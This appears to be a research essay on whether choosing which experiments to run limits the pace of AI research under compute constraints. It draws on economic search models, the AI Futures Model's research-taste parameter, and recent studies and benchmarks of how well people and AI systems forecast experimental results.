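Selection and compute usually limit progress together. A lab that could test every idea would not need forecasts, so selection becomes a bottleneck only when tests are scarce. If coding takes little effort, tests are scarce because compute is limited. Once r is close to 1, or the waiting ideas are all about equally good, better selection adds little and the lab needs more tests.

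Coding is probably not the main limit on the number of runs at a lab like the one Kokotajlo and Lifland describe, where the chips are always running somebody's experiment. They consider an AI system that matches the best human coder, works 30 times as fast, and is efficient enough for a company to run 30 copies per researcher on 5% of its compute. They guess that it would speed up coding about 100-fold but research only fivefold, since people would still have to wait for runs, discuss the results and decide what to try next. If the system also matched the best researchers at those decisions, they guess it would speed up research 25-fold. They attribute the additional factor of five to skills other than coding, mainly choosing experiments, and acknowledge that both estimates of the research speedup are partly intuition.

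Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews in which AI researchers considered a similar case. They expected that the time experiments take would remain a constraint, but thought abundant labour could make it possible to learn significantly more from limited compute, partly through better choices of projects and research directions. Their guesses for the overall speedup ranged from 2-fold to 20-fold. A 20-fold speedup requires much better experiments as well as faster work.

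A lack of ideas can limit a lab even when it has a long list of proposals. According to *Does AI speed up research?* (2026), AI agents in March 2026 could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a professional's work, but running an agent twice did not produce two weeks' worth. The post's explanation is that the agent finds only the easy improvements, so a second run has none left to find. The selection example should therefore count only distinct ideas, and a thousand copies of one agent may add very few.

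The post concludes that AI systems lack the taste to find groundbreaking ideas, but the apples illustrate a slightly different problem. An agent that cannot propose a good idea may still recognise one, and a lab could then use it to rank proposals from people. A lab whose agents can do neither would gain little from running more of them, even with plenty of compute.

### Parallel projects, search order and record-breaking draws

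Economists have studied parts of this problem since at least 1961, when Richard Nelson published *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts*. He asked whether a developer should pick one design at the start or begin several and choose among them later. If early work is cheap and reveals a lot, starting several can be worthwhile, even though the developer will abandon all but one.

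Returns to adding parallel projects diminish quickly. If the value of designs is normally distributed and early work reveals it exactly, the best of two designs is on average 0.56 standard deviations better than a single design. The gain is 1.03 with four designs, 1.42 with eight and 1.77 with 16. Each doubling requires twice as many extra projects as the one before and adds less. Nelson argues for more parallel projects when the designs differ widely and when the early stage is informative and a small part of the total cost. By the same logic, an AI lab should run many small tests before a near-frontier experiment if the small tests predict its result well. If early results have a correlation of only 0.5 with final ones, the gain from eight parallel projects falls from 1.42 to 0.71 standard deviations.

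Martin Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) deals with the order of the tests. A searcher faces a set of closed boxes, each with its own opening cost and its own known range of possible prizes, and can keep only one prize. Weitzman showed that the searcher should give each box a score, z, which satisfies

cost of opening = expected amount by which the prize exceeds z

counting the excess as zero when the prize is smaller than z. The best strategy is to open the box with the highest score first, then the next highest, and to stop when the best prize so far is larger than the score of every closed box.

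Suppose each test costs 1. Idea A is equally likely to be worth 2 or 4, while idea B has a one-in-five chance of being worth 12 and is otherwise worth nothing. Although A has the higher average value (3 against 2.4), B has the higher score (7 against 2), so the lab should test B first. It then needs to test A only if B fails. This order yields 3.0 on average after costs, compared with 2.8 for testing A first.

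Ranking ideas by expected value can therefore be a mistake, because a lab can drop an idea that fails. A good selector also has to judge how good an idea could turn out to be, which a single correlation between forecasts and results doesn't capture. Weitzman's rule assumes that the searcher opens one box at a time, that the prizes are independent, and that only one prize can be used. But AI labs run many tests at once, learn about related ideas from each result, and can often combine several improvements in one model. His scores still help explain why long shots deserve some of the budget, but they don't give an AI lab an exact ranking.

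Samuel Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) explains why the number of inventions need not grow with the number of researchers. In his model, researchers draw new techniques at random from a distribution, and a technique is useful only if it beats the best one known. If the distribution doesn't change, the hundredth draw has a one in 100 chance of setting a record, and the thousandth has a one in 1,000 chance. A hundred draws produce about five records on average, and a thousand produce only about seven and a half.

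The size of the improvements depends on how common extremely good ideas are. If the quality of ideas is normally distributed, the best of 100 ideas is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 standard deviations above. With a Pareto distribution, which has far more extreme values, drawing ten times as many ideas multiplies the typical best value by 10^(1/k), or about 3.2 if k is 2. A lower k makes extreme values more common. In Kortum's model, steady growth in research produces steady percentage growth in productivity only with a distribution of this kind.

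A draw in Kortum's model includes finding out how good the technique is. For an AI lab with a full queue of ideas to test, each test is therefore a draw, and researchers who only propose ideas add none. Selecting ideas better lets the lab draw from a better part of the distribution. If the values of AI ideas resemble a Pareto distribution more than a normal one, a few ideas account for most of the progress, so what matters is forecasting the very best ideas well. A researcher could then have a respectable r across ordinary proposals and still miss the most valuable one.

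### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind AI 2027, gives selection its own term in a forecast of AI progress. Here L covers only coding labour, and q stands for selection skill, which the group calls research taste. In its main equations, coding labour and experimental compute produce experiment throughput, X, and selection skill multiplies the result:

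X = [a × E^(0.65 × rho) + (1 − a) × L^(0.5 × rho)]^(1/rho)

research effort F = q × X

growth rate of A = theta × A^(−beta) × F

The median value of rho is −0.155, so sigma is about 0.87 and labour and compute are mild complements. Labour has an exponent of 0.5, a parallelisation penalty that makes four times as many coders count as only twice the labour. The penalty doesn't apply to speed, so coders who work four times as fast count as four times the labour. The exponent of 0.65 on compute means ten times the compute counts as about 4.5 times. Both penalties apply before the inputs combine, so the labour penalty doesn't lower the ceiling. L combines many coding tasks, with a rho of −2 between them, so the tasks that AI systems can't yet do limit total coding output.

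The ceiling on research speed, reached with unlimited coding labour, depends on compute's weight, a. The group's 90% interval for this ceiling runs from 2 to 201 times today's speed. The range's logarithmic midpoint is about 20, which implies an a of 0.63 when rho is −0.155. With E and q fixed, ten times as many coders then give 1.5 times the throughput, 100 times as many give 2.1 and 1,000 times as many give 2.9. With 1,000 times as many coders, throughput would rise only 1.3-fold if the ceiling were 2, and 5.5-fold if it were 201. Making coders 100 times as fast would raise throughput 3.9-fold with a ceiling of 20, fairly close to Kokotajlo and Lifland's earlier guess of five.

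Selection skill has no such penalty, so doubling q doubles research effort at any level of throughput. With the same numbers, the lab would need nearly six times as much experimental compute to double research effort through compute alone.

The model assumes that q varies lognormally among human researchers, so each standard deviation of skill multiplies q by the same factor. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median and has 3.7 times the median's q, so that factor is about 1.5. Average q is then only 1.09 times the median. Raising everyone to the 99.9th percentile would therefore make research 3.4 times as fast, while a thousand times the coding labour would make it 2.9 times as fast.

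In the model, choosing which ideas to test gradually becomes the bottleneck as coding gets faster, because labour's share of the throughput formula shrinks while the return to selection skill (q) stays the same. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, coding becomes about ten times faster at roughly the time AI systems reach the selection skill of a median researcher at an AI company.

### Where the values come from

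The AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameters rest on data, and describes the others as "intuitive guesses". The group estimated how research would respond to extreme changes, such as a tenth of the experimental compute or unlimited coding labour, and chose values of rho and the compute exponent for the throughput formula that fit those estimates. Its rho of −0.155 therefore summarises judgements about labs under conditions that nobody has observed. The value falls inside Davidson's preferred range of −0.2 to 0, but he got that range in much the same way, so the agreement adds little evidence.

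The labour exponent of 0.5 is a judgement about how much coders duplicate or obstruct one another's work. It implies a slightly larger parallelisation penalty than the exponent of 0.6 that Forethought uses for all research labour.

The figure of 3.7 is the median estimate of Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers. AI 2027 had put the gap in taste between a company's median and best researchers at about threefold. The developers also cite a survey of 12 people, whose answers implied that a standard deviation of skill is worth about as much near the top of the profession as between the median and the top. That supports the lognormal assumption within the human range, but the developers advise taking the survey with "a huge grain of salt".

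For AI systems, q rises with effective training compute, A × T. The developers estimated the rate from how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on other measures. This assumes that selection skill improves at a similar pace to skills that are easier to test. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland raised this rate from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, and the top-to-median ratio from 3.7 to 4, after seeing early results from a new test of selection skill. Brendan Halstead, another of the developers, uses 2.69 and 4.35, and Kokotajlo uses 3 and 4.

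These differences matter because better selection can speed up progress, which in turn improves selection. If each doubling of A raises q by a factor of 2^m, and labour and all compute stay fixed, then the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(m − beta). When m is greater than beta, selection improves faster than ideas get harder to find, and progress keeps accelerating with no increase in coding or compute. The developers call this a taste-only singularity. With Lifland's median values in December 2025, m was a little too small for this, and each doubling of the speedup from AI would take 20% longer than the one before, though the doublings got faster in 38% of his simulations.

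If beta and the other values stayed the same, Lifland's new estimates would reduce the 20% to about 6%, while Kokotajlo's would make each doubling about 11% shorter than the last. Whether the median case accelerates by this route therefore depends on a modest disagreement about selection skill. The same update also slowed the model's forecasts somewhat by adding the time needed to train a new model before a better algorithm has any effect on capability.

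### Criticisms and replies

A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forum version of the announcement, objected to the model's averaging of selection skill across a company's staff. The commenter argued that the best few researchers often set the direction for everyone else, so they should count for more than their share of the headcount. Suppose a lab has 999 median researchers and one with 3.7 times their skill. Averaging gives the lab a q of 1.003. If the best researcher decides how to use half of the experimental compute, 2.35 is a better figure.

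The developers replied that they had intended to replace the average but ran out of time. They thought a faithful version would be complicated because it would have to track how much compute each person and AI system controls. They added that the model leaves out the possibility that people and AI systems have complementary strengths in choosing experiments.

The error affects both the starting point and the gains. If labs already let their best people choose the important experiments, present-day q is higher than the average suggests, and raising everyone else to the same standard yields less than a 3.4-fold gain. But an AI system slightly better than the best person could take over the most important decisions immediately. In the model, AI systems replace the worst selectors first, so the benefit arrives slowly and then speeds up.

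The same reader doubted that the gains from selection skill keep multiplying far beyond the human range. Under the model's rule, a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would find ideas about 50 times as good as the median researcher's. The developers replied that the full model includes limits that slow this growth, and that they meant the exponential rule mainly as an approximation around the human range.

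The selection example gives another reason for doubt. With 100 ideas and an r of 0.2, perfect forecasts would improve the average tested idea only fivefold, and with an r of 0.6 they would improve it by at most two thirds. Better ranking of the same proposals could not produce a fiftyfold gain in either case. The AI Futures Project's definition of taste also includes setting research directions and learning from results, so q covers proposing better ideas and designing more informative experiments. That makes large values of q more plausible, but it makes q harder to measure, since a test of how well someone ranks proposals captures only part of it.

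Other objections concern throughput. The reader questioned whether the formula holds at extreme ratios of labour to compute, since very capable researchers might need less compute per experiment or coordinate better than people do. The developers agreed that the model should ideally use different parallelisation penalties for AI systems and humans. Like Davidson, Lifland thinks a lab with abundant labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. The model leaves this out, which is partly why Lifland shortens his own forecasts. If he is right, the limit that makes selection so valuable is looser than the formula implies.

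The same reader asked why the model assigns fixed shares of compute to experiments, training and AI labour instead of using the best split. One of the developers replied that it isn't clear what "best" means. A lab that wanted the most capable AI model by the end of the year would use all its compute for experiments first and then switch entirely to training, which no company does.

A more fundamental criticism is that the model treats selection skill as a general ability, although researchers acquire it by running experiments and seeing the results. *You can't skip exploration* divides research into throughput, the insight gained from each experiment, and how well experiments are chosen. A commenter on the AI Futures post similarly argued that taste is a stock that grows with experience and becomes outdated as research moves to larger models and unfamiliar methods. Reading every textbook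 and interviewing every expert would give an AI system a good start, but it would not keep that stock up to date.

Suppose every experiment adds a fixed amount to researchers' judgement, q, and a fixed share of q goes stale each month. In the long run, q is then proportional to throughput, X, and research effort, q × X, is proportional to X². With a ceiling of 20, a lab that loses nine tenths of its experimental compute would slow down 2.7-fold at first and about sevenfold once its researchers' judgement had decayed. A lab with ten times the coding labour would eventually speed up 2.2-fold instead of 1.5-fold, though the eventual speed-up would be smaller if judgement went stale faster when progress was faster.

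In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, q for AI systems depends on effective training compute, so a lab could improve its selection by training a better model, even if it ran no more experiments. Which version is closer to the truth depends on how well judgement carries over from familiar experiments to new ones. If it carries over well, old results and general reasoning ability can keep improving the choice of experiments on a fixed budget. If it doesn't, a lab has to use part of that budget on experiments it runs mainly so that its researchers can learn what to try next.

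## How well do people and AI systems pick the ideas that work?

The selection example assumed values for r, the correlation between forecasts and the true value of ideas. No AI company appears to have published a measurement of r, but several studies since 2024 come close. They recorded people's or models' judgements before an experiment and compared them with the result.

### Picking the better of two ideas

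Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether language models could predict which of two methods compared in a conference paper had won on most of the paper's benchmarks, without seeing the results. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of methods and gave it a tool for finding and summarising earlier papers. It picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Leading models of the time scored about 50% without the fine-tuning, even with the same tool.

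That 50% may understate the model's skill. Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite order, and marked a model wrong if its two answers disagreed. A model that always chose the first idea would therefore score zero. A model that answered consistently on 80% of pairs and scored 50% overall would be right on 62% of the pairs it answered consistently.

They also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) to judge 45 pairs, with five people voting on each. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the fine-tuned system on 29 (64.4%). The best researchers on each topic, picked after the results were in, got 27 right in total. With so few pairs, the system's true accuracy on such questions could be from 50% to 77%. The researchers spent nine minutes on a typical pair, much less than a lab would spend before an expensive run. Their votes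 also showed little agreement beyond chance. Each researcher agreed with the majority of their group 75% of the time, compared with 69% for five people tossing coins.

A pairwise score isn't the same as r, but one can be converted into the other if forecasts and true values follow a joint normal distribution and each pair is a random draw:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

An accuracy of 64.4% then corresponds to an r of 0.44, and 77% to an r of 0.75. If a lab with an r of 0.75 tested the ten ideas it ranked highest out of 100, those ideas would average 1.3 standard deviations above the mean.

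These pairs came from accepted conference papers, and somebody had already thought both methods worth running, so they aren't a random sample of the ideas in a lab's queue. The missing failures could make the test harder than a lab's real choice, because the obviously bad ideas are gone. The test could also be easier, because authors tend to compare their method with ones it beats, and a model might learn to recognise the kind of method that authors present as their own. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy barely depended on whether the newer idea had won, and that adding famous labs' names to the losing ideas didn't mislead the system, but they can't rule out other shortcuts.

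The most realistic test used 33 pairs from unpublished projects, each comparing a new idea with its baseline. The system got 21 right (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. Pairwise accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, although missing the best idea sets a lab back far more than confusing two nearly equal ones.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) built similar comparisons from public leaderboards. Its small fine-tuned models matched or beat frontier models, but the study didn't establish whether the small models would help an agent choose what to work on.

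### What happens to highly rated ideas

Labs more often rate proposals than choose between pairs of them. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), experts judged a language model's ideas for NLP projects more novel than those of human researchers. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 of these ideas carried out, 19 from people and 24 from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They assigned the ideas at random to 43 researchers, who spent 103 hours each on average and wrote up the results. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

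| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after | Correlation, human ideas | Correlation, AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 | 0.21 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 | 0.16 | −0.09 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. The AI ideas ended up with lower scores, although that final difference could be due to chance if each idea counts once. A lab that had chosen from the mixed list by initial rating would have picked mostly AI ideas and gained nothing from doing so.

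The correlations are the nearest published figures to r, and they are very low but imprecise. With 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true value between −0.25 and 0.54. Noise in both scores also pulls the correlation towards zero, because reviewers disagree with one another and some researchers carry out an idea better than others.

Many of the first raters weren't really predicting whether an idea would work, either. One wrote that an idea would deserve publication at any conference if the experiments worked, but that this was hard to predict. Such a rating reflects the idea's value if it works and leaves out the probability that it will. Ratings might be more useful if labs asked for value and probability separately, as Weitzman's rule requires. All 43 projects were also about prompting, where a test takes little compute, so the results may not carry over to ideas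 for training large models.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) compares Claude with the company's own researchers on smaller decisions. Anthropic took sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers and Claude worked together on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before the session got back on track. Each model saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

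Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If those two rates applied to Mythos Preview, it would win half of all comparisons only if researchers had gone wrong at about two thirds of the moments in an ordinary session. If they had gone wrong at a quarter, it would win 31%.

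The judge also knew where the researcher's step had led, but nobody had carried out the model's step. The execution study shows that ideas can look much better before anyone tries them. The 20% result is some evidence that the judge didn't simply prefer Claude's suggestions, though a smaller bias could remain. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because the models were tested on the same moments. Neither figure can be converted into r, because the models proposed their own steps rather than ranking a fixed list.

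### Choosing experiments on a fixed compute budget

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests people's and models' research choices by carrying them out. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight research tasks, including selecting training text and making a model resist hostile prompts, and kept them secret so that no model could have seen the answers. The person or model being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results. The same coding agent, based on Opus 4.8, does all the programming, so differences in coding skill shouldn't affect the score. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100 chip and runs one experiment at a time.

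For comparison, 24 experts worked with the same coding agent and budget, and the best attempt on each task became the baseline. If a model needs 20 GPU-hours to reach a score that took the expert 40, its compute multiplier is 2. This is close to multiplying experimental compute (E), but it measures time on one chip. A lab can't get the same benefit by doubling its number of chips, because it would still have the same number of rounds in which to learn from results.

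GPT-4 had a multiplier of 0.03 and Opus 4.8 had 0.84. Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, reached 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per attempt. The multiplier of frontier models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since, but their final scores relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

Both trends can be right if scores rise quickly at first and then level off. On the flat part of the curve, a slightly better researcher saves a lot of compute. For example, if scores grow with the fifth root of compute, a researcher whose scores are 15% higher at every point matches the expert's final score in half the time. If final scores double every 14.6 months, the multiplier would then double every 2.9 months. So the break in December 2025 may partly reflect models reaching the flat part of the experts'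 curves, in which case judgement has accelerated less than the multiplier suggests.

Models have improved much more slowly at forecasting. Jaffe and Sherburn asked them to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description of each and the results of earlier ones. The latest models' error is about halfway between the error from repeating the previous score and the lowest error that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of that gap by October 2030. Much of the recent gain in the multiplier therefore probably comes from proposing better experiments and making better use of results. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was still improving its submission after 30 GPU-hours in 43% of its runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5.

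The experts remained better at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest of them used their first experiment to measure the random variation between runs and later ignored any smaller gain, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Neither people nor models were very inventive. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions.

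The tasks also have quick and reliable scores, whereas frontier research seldom has a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. That drop could be due to chance, and the experts weren't tested on this harder version.

Applying TasteVal's recent trend to all of selection skill raises the AI Futures Model's probability of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% under Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings. This assumes that results from one chip carry over to frontier labs, and that models are getting better at choosing research problems as fast as at choosing experiments. TasteVal doesn't test the second assumption, because it gives every participant the problem.

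### Learning from earlier results

Knowledge from earlier experiments helps language models predict the results of new ones, which bears on whether a lab must keep running experiments to maintain good judgement. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested this with more than 2,600 records of experiments on training and running models, which together represent over 171,000 H100 GPU-hours. Knowledge from the same research setting raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27. In a search with a fixed budget for trying candidates, it increased the best gain by 15.8%. Knowledge from other settings increased the best gain by 11.6%, so most of the benefit carried over. Adding such knowledge could help more than switching models or having the same model think for longer.

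Reading seems to help forecasters pick ideas less than past experimental results do. In *rTaste* (2026), an agent proposes five small experiments and forecasts which will reach a threshold fixed in advance. Its forecasts beat a simple base rate, but its own reading and searching gave it no measurable advantage over the same model acting as a judge. Wen and colleagues similarly found that models given only a search tool stayed near 50%, while training on past outcomes improved them. This favours the view that skill at selecting ideas accumulates through experiments. The records behind that skill took an average of about 65 GPU-hours each, so a lab short of compute can't easily add more, although it can make better use of the ones it has.

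Even imperfect forecasts can save compute when an agent has more candidate ideas than it can run. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) used a language model to pick the most promising candidates before running them. The agent then reached its usual 24-hour result in about 15 hours, equivalent to having 1.6 times the compute. This held both for a version that only read plans, code and earlier attempts and for one that also ran small pilot experiments.

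Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, relied more directly on results. Their system turned hundreds of a model's ideas into code, ran them, and asked the model for variations on the successful ones. On a task of improving how a small model is trained in mathematics, the best idea raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best student solution in a Stanford course (68.8%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that idea in the second round of search, and later rounds did not improve on it. On a pretraining task, the best result was far behind the human record.

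They also tried training a model to propose ideas that score well. The model's average idea improved but its best idea didn't, because it settled on a few simple changes that were easy to implement. In Kortum's terms, the training raised the middle of the distribution but cut off the upper tail, which produces the records.

### Open-ended projects

Choosing well among experiments is only part of running a project. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes using a chain of six AI agents to attempt four machine-learning papers with as little human help as possible. The researchers started from more than 135 published papers, had language models review the resulting ideas, and consulted the source papers' authors before settling on four. Three of the four failed during coding or evaluation. The fourth produced a paper on why a plausible way of detecting attempts to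 bypass a chatbot's safety rules doesn't work. A conference that required AI systems as first authors accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions, including this one.

Trehan and Chopra list weak scientific taste among six recurring problems, but the failures provide little evidence about whether the ideas were good. In one project, the coding agent hit time limits after completing only 1% of the planned training. It then replaced the method with a simpler, more familiar one, so nobody learned whether the original would have worked. The success rate of one in four therefore reflects the whole process and can't be used to estimate how well the ideas were chosen.

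Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave stronger agents much more time. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave agents running Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use per question, plus GPU credits. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

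The agents' first ideas closely resembled the directions taken in the original research, so they weren't the main problem. But the agents tested these ideas on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, and then treated the failures as findings. In the selection example, we assumed that testing an idea shows how good it is. With tests this weak, a lab can discard a good idea that it had correctly chosen, and a higher r wouldn't prevent that.

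Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, nearly all the same problems appeared.

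Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written them, and may also have preferred their own approach to the question. These biases could easily lower a borderline score but are less likely to explain ratings this low. The models are no longer the newest, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test later ones.

Companies also seem reluctant to let AI agents make the larger choices. *rTaste* cites a METR risk assessment of agents inside four frontier labs. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found no evidence that any of the labs relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets.

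### Is selection improving as fast as coding?

On a rough comparison of Anthropic's figures, Claude appears to have improved faster at completing coding tasks than at choosing the next step in research. Its success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026, a ninefold increase in the odds of success. Between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, released about five months apart, the odds of proposing a better next step than the researcher's at a detour rose only 1.7-fold. Claude judged the results in both cases, but one measure is success at a task and the other is a comparison with a person, so the difference in pace is only suggestive.

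| Skill | Measure | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Length of software tasks that models can complete | About 4 months, previously 7 |
| Coding | Speed-up that Claude achieves on a small training program | About 2.7 months, May 2025 to April 2026 |
| Selection | TasteVal compute multiplier | 3.0 months since December 2025, previously 14 |
| Selection | TasteVal final score | 14.6 months |

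The 2.7-month doubling time comes from a rise in the speed-up from about 3-fold to 52-fold. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting program is. Doubling times on different scales don't measure the same amount of progress, as TasteVal's two measures show.

On nearly all of this evidence, AI systems improved faster at coding than at picking ideas until late 2025. Since then, they may have improved about as fast at choosing experiments on short tasks with clear scores as at coding, if the compute multiplier is the right measure. They have improved more slowly at forecasting results. We can't compare coding with choosing a research problem or recognising that a whole approach has failed, because nobody has yet published the same open-ended test of these skills on successive models.

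## How does extra research time turn into results under a compute limit?

A lab that can't buy more chips can still give its researchers more time, either by letting projects run longer or by helping them work faster. The benefit depends on whether the lab wants an answer sooner or more answers per month.

### Delay and throughput

Faster researchers can't shorten experimental runs, which limits how much they can reduce the time from a question to its answer. If a research cycle takes three days of work and two days of running experiments, working ten times as fast cuts the cycle from five days to 2.3. However fast the researchers work, the runs still take two days, so the cycle can't become more than 2.5 times as fast.

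Delay matters most when each experiment depends on the result of the previous one. Ten such cycles take 50 days now and would take 23 with the faster researchers.

Throughput, the number of answers in a given period, follows a different rule because a researcher can prepare one experiment while another runs. At the original pace, a researcher who never waits for a run to finish prepares ten experiments in 30 days. At ten times the pace, the researcher prepares 100, and the lab needs enough chips for about seven runs at once to keep up. If it has chips for only one run at a time, it completes 15 experiments in 30 days, just 1.5 times as many as before. Running cycles in parallel therefore beats the 2.5-fold limit only while the lab has spare chips.

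*Pseudocode for the model*, an undated draft for a simulation of AI research, falls between these cases. It splits each experiment into design, programming, running and analysis, and assumes that AI progress speeds up every stage except the run, though better monitoring can cut a run short. Each team can have at most three experiments running at once. Under that limit, and with no change in monitoring, the researcher above would complete about 3.9 times as many experiments by working ten times as fast, and at most 4.5 times as many at any speed.

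Researchers also learn less from parallel runs than from the same number of sequential runs, because they cannot use the result of one run to design another that has already started.

### More hours on the same machine

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, compares people and AI agents on machine-learning engineering tasks with the same hardware. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI reports that the best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the people scored twice as high as the agents. If the agents did at least as well with 32 hours as with two, the human score must have risen at least eightfold while the time budget rose 16-fold.

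A shortage of compute doesn't explain why the agents fell behind, since people kept improving on the same machines. But the eightfold rise reflects growth in both research labour (L) and experimental compute (E), because a machine available for 32 hours provides 16 times as many GPU-hours as one available for two. Someone with 32 hours to think and two hours of machine time would probably have scored lower, though these results don't show by how much.

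Newer models have kept up with people for longer on some tasks. In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 needed about 17 GPU-hours to match what experts achieved in 40. Extra time helped much less in Kirgis and colleagues' open-ended projects, where agents gave up their most ambitious aims early.

### Two years of the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun shows what people achieve over a much longer period. In this public contest, volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. All official runs use eight H100 chips, and contestants can change almost anything about the training method. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up. Because the hardware and target loss are fixed, training time is a rough inverse measure of algorithmic efficiency (A).

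Much of that speed-up required little new research. METR (2026) classified the first 77 records, which together made training 31 times as fast. Ideas that contestants imported from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speed-up, adaptations of existing ideas gave 3.0-fold, and inventions gave 1.6-fold. One contestant made training 30% faster mainly by switching to a newly released library. Inventions made up a third of the later records but only one of the first 20. That one was Muon, a training method that developers have since used in much larger models, including Kimi K2.

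In July 2026, METR (2026) estimated how much labour the later records took. Two of the most active contributors said that six of their records had taken 142 hours in total, for a combined gain of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. A language model that read the code and discussion behind every record estimated ten hours per 1%. Its estimates were lower than the contributors' own figures, so METR scaled the ten hours up to 16. At $150 an hour, 16 hours is about $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

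Individual records varied widely around the average. One gain of 1.3% took five hours, while a gain of 0.3% took 16. Most of the time went into ideas that failed. For one record, a contributor spent about 20 hours exploring, mostly without success, and then three to five hours tuning the idea that worked. The largest of the six gains, 3.1%, took about three days of trying some 30 ideas, most of which failed.

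One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Each had spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, or roughly $240 to $320 per record, compared with $3,600 for the 24 hours of work that an average record took. The speedrun therefore shows the return to labour when tests are very cheap. A lab that has to confirm its ideas in near-frontier experiments should expect a lower return.

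The labour needed for each 1% gain stayed about the same as the training time fell from three minutes to 1.5. In the standard models' growth equation, this means a beta close to zero over that range, so ideas did not get noticeably harder to find. At 16 hours of labour per 1%, halving the training time takes about 1,100 hours. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range.

Even over this range, the evidence is weak. The contributors also said that records hadn't become quicker to find, but the figures for most records are the language model's estimates, which matched the contributors' hours poorly and didn't correlate with the size of the gain. If these estimates are mostly noise, they would show no trend even if there were one.

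The total also leaves out general thinking. One contributor estimated this at about 500 hours over the year, or 28 hours for each of 18 records. Adding that to the 24 hours METR counted for an average record would roughly double the hours needed for a 1% gain.

### The expenditure horizon

METR compared AI agents with the human figure. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and a person would achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to do better on small budgets and people on large ones, so below the horizon the agent achieves more for the same money.

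METR gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 for chips and model use combined, and started them from record 78. Each model could use 32 H100 chips continuously and run experiments in parallel over five days. Training times vary by chance, so METR re-ran every apparent improvement more than 40 times.

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no progress. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 gained the most, about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced a gain of 4%.

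The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress.

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon, Opus 4.8 | Horizon, GPT-5.5 |
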